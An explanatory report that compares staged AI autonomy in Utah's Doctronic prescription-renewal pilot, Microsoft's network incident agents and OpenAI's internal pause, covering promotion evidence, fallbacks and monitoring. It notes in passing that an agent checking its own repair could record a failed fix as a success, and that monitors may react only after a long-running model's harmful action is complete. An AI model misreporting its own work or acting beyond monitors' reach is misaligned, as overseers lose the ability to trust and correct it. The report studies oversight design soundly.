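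The new rule for phase one requires much more evidence. The agreement's drug list uses classes such as cardiovascular, metabolic and mental health. If the state used nine such groups, the system would need 2,250 reviewed prescriptions to leave phase one completely, instead of 250.

A group can still be too broad. The drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a stronger drug that people with an irregular heartbeat take to prevent clots. If most of the 250 prescriptions were for aspirin, the class could advance with very little evidence about apixaban. The state has handled some drugs individually by removing them from the list, including butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

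#### Benchmarks without numbers

After reaching 250, the company also needs the state's approval to advance. The agreement lists what the company must measure in phase one: how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the renewal reaches the pharmacy without a technical fault. It doesn't set a passing score for any of these measures.

The first measure is an odd benchmark for safety, since a less careful system would approve more requests. With the thresholds missing, officials must use their own judgement after seeing the results, and could reasonably accept or reject 91% agreement. Utah has been more specific in newer pilots, in which AI systems start treatment instead of renewing it. Two physicians must approve every prescription at first, and the system can apply to advance only after at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops over hundreds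 of cases.

Doctronic also supported its application with a study in which its own staff compared the AI with clinicians on 500 urgent-care visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of visits, and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. This is weak evidence for renewals, because diagnosing a new patient is different from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

#### The first five months

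In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The table applies the published percentages to a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

| Requests | AI's decision | Physicians' view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 655 | Renew | The first reviewer agreed |
| 43 | Renew | The first reviewer wanted more information, but a second found renewal appropriate |
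| 22 | Renew | Neither found renewal appropriate on the information available |
| 193 | Pass to a physician | The physician agreed |
| 87 | Pass to a physician | The physician thought the AI was too cautious |

The first physician reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two reviewers agreed with 97%. The second figure is generous because the second reviewers saw only the disputed cases, so they could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If they had also read the approved cases and objected to 9% of them, both reviewers would have approved only 83% of the recommendations.

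Doctors differ among themselves, so some objections reflect the reviewer more than the AI, which is a reason to consult a second physician. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If the newer pilots' 95% standard applied to Doctronic, the system would fail on the first reviewer's opinion but pass on the more generous measure.

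The reviewers worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in reaching phase two. The company charges $4 per renewal, and a physician who cost $120 an hour would use up that fee in two minutes. That interest is a good reason for the independent review the state has begun, though it doesn't mean the reviewers were lenient. The published results don't include a test with planted errors.

Another limitation is that the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness, a physician reading its notes might approve the renewal without learning that the patient had fallen twice. To find such omissions, physicians would have to interview some patients themselves, without seeing the AI's notes.

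The percentages are also uncertain because the sample was small. The 95% confidence interval for the first reviewers' agreement would be about 84% to 96% if the sample was 100 recommendations, and about 87% to 94% if it was 250. Even 250 renewals without a serious error would show only that the rate of such errors was probably below about 1.2%. If there were none in all 1,250 cases of phases one and two, that limit would fall to about 0.24%.

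Agreement between physicians and the AI doesn't show whether patients are better or worse off. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases from none to "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the state judged that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits and plans to measure most of them in later phases.

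The results help show what a promotion would change. If the AI and the reviewers behaved as before, about 65 renewals for every 1,000 requests in phase two would reach a pharmacy before a physician asked for more information. In phase three, with a 10% sample, physicians would see only six or seven of those 65. Most might be harmless, but a patient could be taking the medicine for up to 90 days before the next renewal.

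#### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that a renewal is a medical decision, in which a physician should check the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works. According to the board, a patient who keeps renewing without that assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

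The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), points out that a physician was still approving every renewal. It adds that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot.

Full physician review is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't address the board's objection to phases two and three, when renewals go out before anyone reviews them. In those phases, the state has to rely on the AI's questions and the required visits.

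Doctronic makes a better argument against the board in its proposal, where it points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If that is the usual practice, an AI system that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement, even if it is worse than a careful appointment. The pilot's published results don't show whether it is an improvement, because they compare the AI's decisions with those of physicians reading its notes. A fairer test would compare how often the AI and ordinary medical practices identify patients whose treatment needs to change.

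The board and the state have since formed a joint working group. The state has also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 proposals for new pilots, so experts' time could become scarce before any of the systems reaches full autonomy.

#### Scope creep and model changes

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an approved AI tool without the scrutiny that the original received. She also finds the contract unclear about the company's responsibility if an error injures a patient. The state's slides list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group and mention changes to the terms of service to clarify liability.

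Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since reviewers found 31% of the referrals to physicians overcautious. His co-founder Matt Pavelle hopes to add drugs such as injectables once the system has proved safe. The state has said it isn't in a hurry to reduce the overcaution.

The agreement controls changes to the drug list more tightly than changes to the model. The company can't renew a drug that isn't on the list, so adding injectables would require the state's written consent. But the agreement doesn't name a model or version, and it doesn't require the physicians' review to restart when the model changes. The attached proposal includes regular updates and the use of clinical outcomes to train the AI. The company could therefore rely on evidence from a cautious version to deploy a more permissive one.

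The risk is limited in phase one, because physicians would see the new version's recommendations before patients received anything, but it would be much greater in phase three. Suppose the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and an update raised the share of harmful ones from 1% to 5%. A 5% sample would contain two or three of the month's 50 harmful renewals. The state could require the company to report every model change and return the affected medication groups to phase one. So far, the state lists monitoring AI systems as they change as one of the regulatory models it wants to study.

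In October 2026 Utah expanded the medical work it allows AI to do, adding pilots for first prescriptions for acne, prescription renewals and pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The new companies have their own agreements and the state reviewed their plans separately, so this isn't quite the scope creep that Mello describes. The acne system may prescribe only certain creams and gels, and must not treat minors or anyone who is pregnant. The state is also bringing in outside evaluators, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026).

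#### Stopping the pilot

Either the state's AI office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office may ask for further reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement becomes void and the ordinary rules apply again.

The agreement doesn't describe a smaller step, such as returning one group of drugs to phase one after a serious error. The state could probably order this, because the company must follow any additional safeguards that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy prescribes, but the system would keep sending renewals while someone decided. In the newer acne and therapy pilots, a severe injury or critical failure immediately stops autonomous operation and returns the system to full physician review, and the company must report the event within 24 hours. The office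 doesn't list this rule among those for Doctronic.

Doctronic's system hasn't needed such a fallback, as far as the public record shows, because it hasn't left phase one. Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still there seven months after the partnership began, and the later FAQ doesn't mention any medication group advancing. The agreement's first term was due to end in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state. The pilot may have spent its whole first year at Level 1. That would be slow for a plan that originally needed 250 patients, but it would also show that the state didn't promote the system just to keep to a schedule.

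### Microsoft's network agents

Cloud networks constantly have hardware failures, faulty configurations and software bugs, and engineers may take hours to repair a single fault. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes AI agents that do this work with increasing autonomy. Malik works on networking for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The paper places the system at "a major cloud provider" without naming the company.

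Four agents handle each incident. The first classifies it and decides whether the system may handle it. The second looks for a cause and writes a repair plan, including the conditions for giving up. The third saves the state of the equipment and makes the changes. The fourth checks whether the repair worked, keeps watching for a set period, and restores the earlier state if the problem returns.

The system has five autonomy levels:

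- **Advisory:** an agent suggests actions, and a person carries them out.
- **Supervised:** the agent acts after a person approves.
- **Monitored:** the agent acts alone, and a person reviews the action later.
- **Autonomous:** the agent handles approved categories of incident without human involvement.
- **Self-improving:** the agent can also change its own procedures based on results.

The first is like Level 0, except that the person sees the suggestion and may follow it. The next two match Levels 1 and 2. The autonomous level may go further than Level 3, since the description doesn't require people to check even a sample.

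Each category of incident can have its own autonomy level. An agent moves up a level by staying within set limits on five measures throughout an evaluation period: how often it resolves incidents, how long it takes, how often its actions are wrong or unnecessary, how often the system reverses them, and how often people override it. Using several measures makes it harder for a fast but error-prone agent to qualify.

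Demotion is automatic. If the failure rate in one category passes a threshold, the agent drops to a lower level for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can return to advisory mode.

#### What the results leave out

Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of incidents without human help when the type of failure is well understood. Across all the categories the system supports, Malik claims only that it resolves "the majority", and the system doesn't handle some kinds of incident at all. If well-understood failures made up half of all incidents, resolving 90% of them would cover 45% of the total.

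The success rate is also high partly because, under the promotion rule, categories become autonomous when the agents have done well on them. The same selection affects the comparison of repair times, which fell from hours to minutes. If the agents take the easy incidents, their repair times should be compared with people's times on equally easy ones. A holdback, in which engineers kept handling a random share of incidents in the same categories, would provide that comparison.

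Unnecessary repairs happened in less than 5% of cases, and none visibly affected customers. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents, so readers can't tell how much the lack of visible customer impact proves. It also omits the number of categories at each level, the thresholds, the length of the evaluation periods, and how many times the system demoted an agent.

The thresholds matter because some categories may be small. If a category has five incidents a week, one failure makes the weekly failure rate 20%. A threshold of 10% would demote the agent after any failure, while waiting for 20 incidents could let a fault continue for four weeks.

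The paper's only author works for the company, and the paper reports no independent check of the results. It is useful as a detailed description of a design reportedly in operation, but it is weaker evidence of how safe that design is.

#### Why networks suit this approach

Some of the success is plausible because a network repair is easier to check and reverse than most actions. The agent can test within minutes whether traffic is flowing, and it can restore a saved configuration. Unlike a refund, the repair is a configuration change, so restoring the old configuration undoes most of it, apart from any traffic lost in the meantime.

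The system also limits how many devices an action can affect and blocks a repair if the remaining equipment couldn't carry the load. It runs fixed checks on every plan the AI writes. These controls work even if the AI's judgement is poor, as long as the checks are correct. An agent that verifies its own repair with an incomplete health check could still record a failed repair as a success.

Returning to advisory mode is harder than restoring a configuration. The paper describes engineers moving from routine repairs to handling unusual failures and improving the system. If a shared fault sent every category of repair back to them at once, they would need enough people and recent practice to do the work by hand. Malik doesn't describe drills for this.

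The paper also doesn't explain what happens to an agent's level when the model behind it changes. The system updates its repair procedures continually, and engineers can add new tools without changing the agents' logic. If a change makes the agents fail more often, automatic demotion should lower their level, but only after the failures have occurred.

### OpenAI's internal pause

In July 2026, OpenAI gave an account of pausing internal use of a long-running model after incidents. It later restored limited access with monitoring.

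A pause is closer to a kill switch than to a fallback. It may be the better choice when nobody knows the cause of an incident. It is also easier for a company's own staff, who can postpone a task or use another model, than for a customer waiting for a refund or a patient who needs a prescription.

OpenAI's return to limited access resembles a new promotion from a lower level. If the refund firm had stopped its agent because of duplicate payments, it could likewise restart the agent with payments of up to $10 and check all of them, instead of immediately returning the whole queue to Level 3. This would test the repair while limiting the money lost if the agent failed again.

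Long tasks are harder to supervise. At Level 1, a person can read a proposed refund in two minutes, but a model that works for hours may take hundreds of steps that each seem reasonable. A monitor can check those steps for a dangerous pattern and stop the task before it ends. This protects less than approval does, because an action such as sending a file may be complete by the time the monitor reacts.

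As the developer, OpenAI can change the model as well as its permissions, unlike an ordinary customer. It also decides itself when the evidence is good enough to restore access, and it has a commercial interest in using its models. The account is therefore good evidence that a company can withdraw autonomy and restore part of it, but weaker evidence that the restored use is safe.

### Comparing the three

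| | Utah and Doctronic | Microsoft's network agents | OpenAI's internal model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segments | Medication groups, under the revised rule | Categories of incident | Limited access after the pause |
| Evidence for more autonomy | At least 250 reviewed prescriptions per group, and state approval | Five performance measures over a set period | Monitoring of the restored use |
| Fallback | The state can order changes or end the pilot | Automatic, for one category or all of them | A pause, then a partial return |
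| Re-audit | Monthly reports, an annual review and an outside evaluation | Automatic review when people often override the agents | A reassessment after incidents |

The deployments differ most in how soon a mistake becomes visible. A failed network repair usually shows within minutes, so Microsoft's agents can quickly build a long record and an automatic rule can respond to failures. A patient may take an unsuitable drug for months before anyone notices, and the harm may then look like a symptom of the illness. In Utah, automatic demotion based on known failures would therefore often come too late, which makes it more valuable to have physicians review each prescription before it is renewed. The refund firm's mistakes show up sooner in its late-delivery queue than in its billing disputes, which banks take weeks to settle.

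The three deployments also differ in who can refuse a promotion. Doctronic needs the state's approval, and because the agreement was published, the medical board and outside researchers could criticise its terms while physicians were still reviewing every case. Microsoft's system promotes agents by its own measures, and OpenAI made the decision about its own model. Internal control is faster, which helps when a network is failing or an agent has to stop, but outsiders see only the figures the company chooses to publish.

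Utah's slower process has already led the state to remove two drugs from the pilot, replace the overall count with one for each medication group, and arrange an outside check of the company's figures. All of this apparently happened before the system sent any renewals without a physician's approval. Microsoft's paper has the better model for what to do after promotion, because one category can lose autonomy under it without stopping the rest. Doctronic's agreement would be stronger with a similar rule for each medication group, written before the first group reaches phase two.
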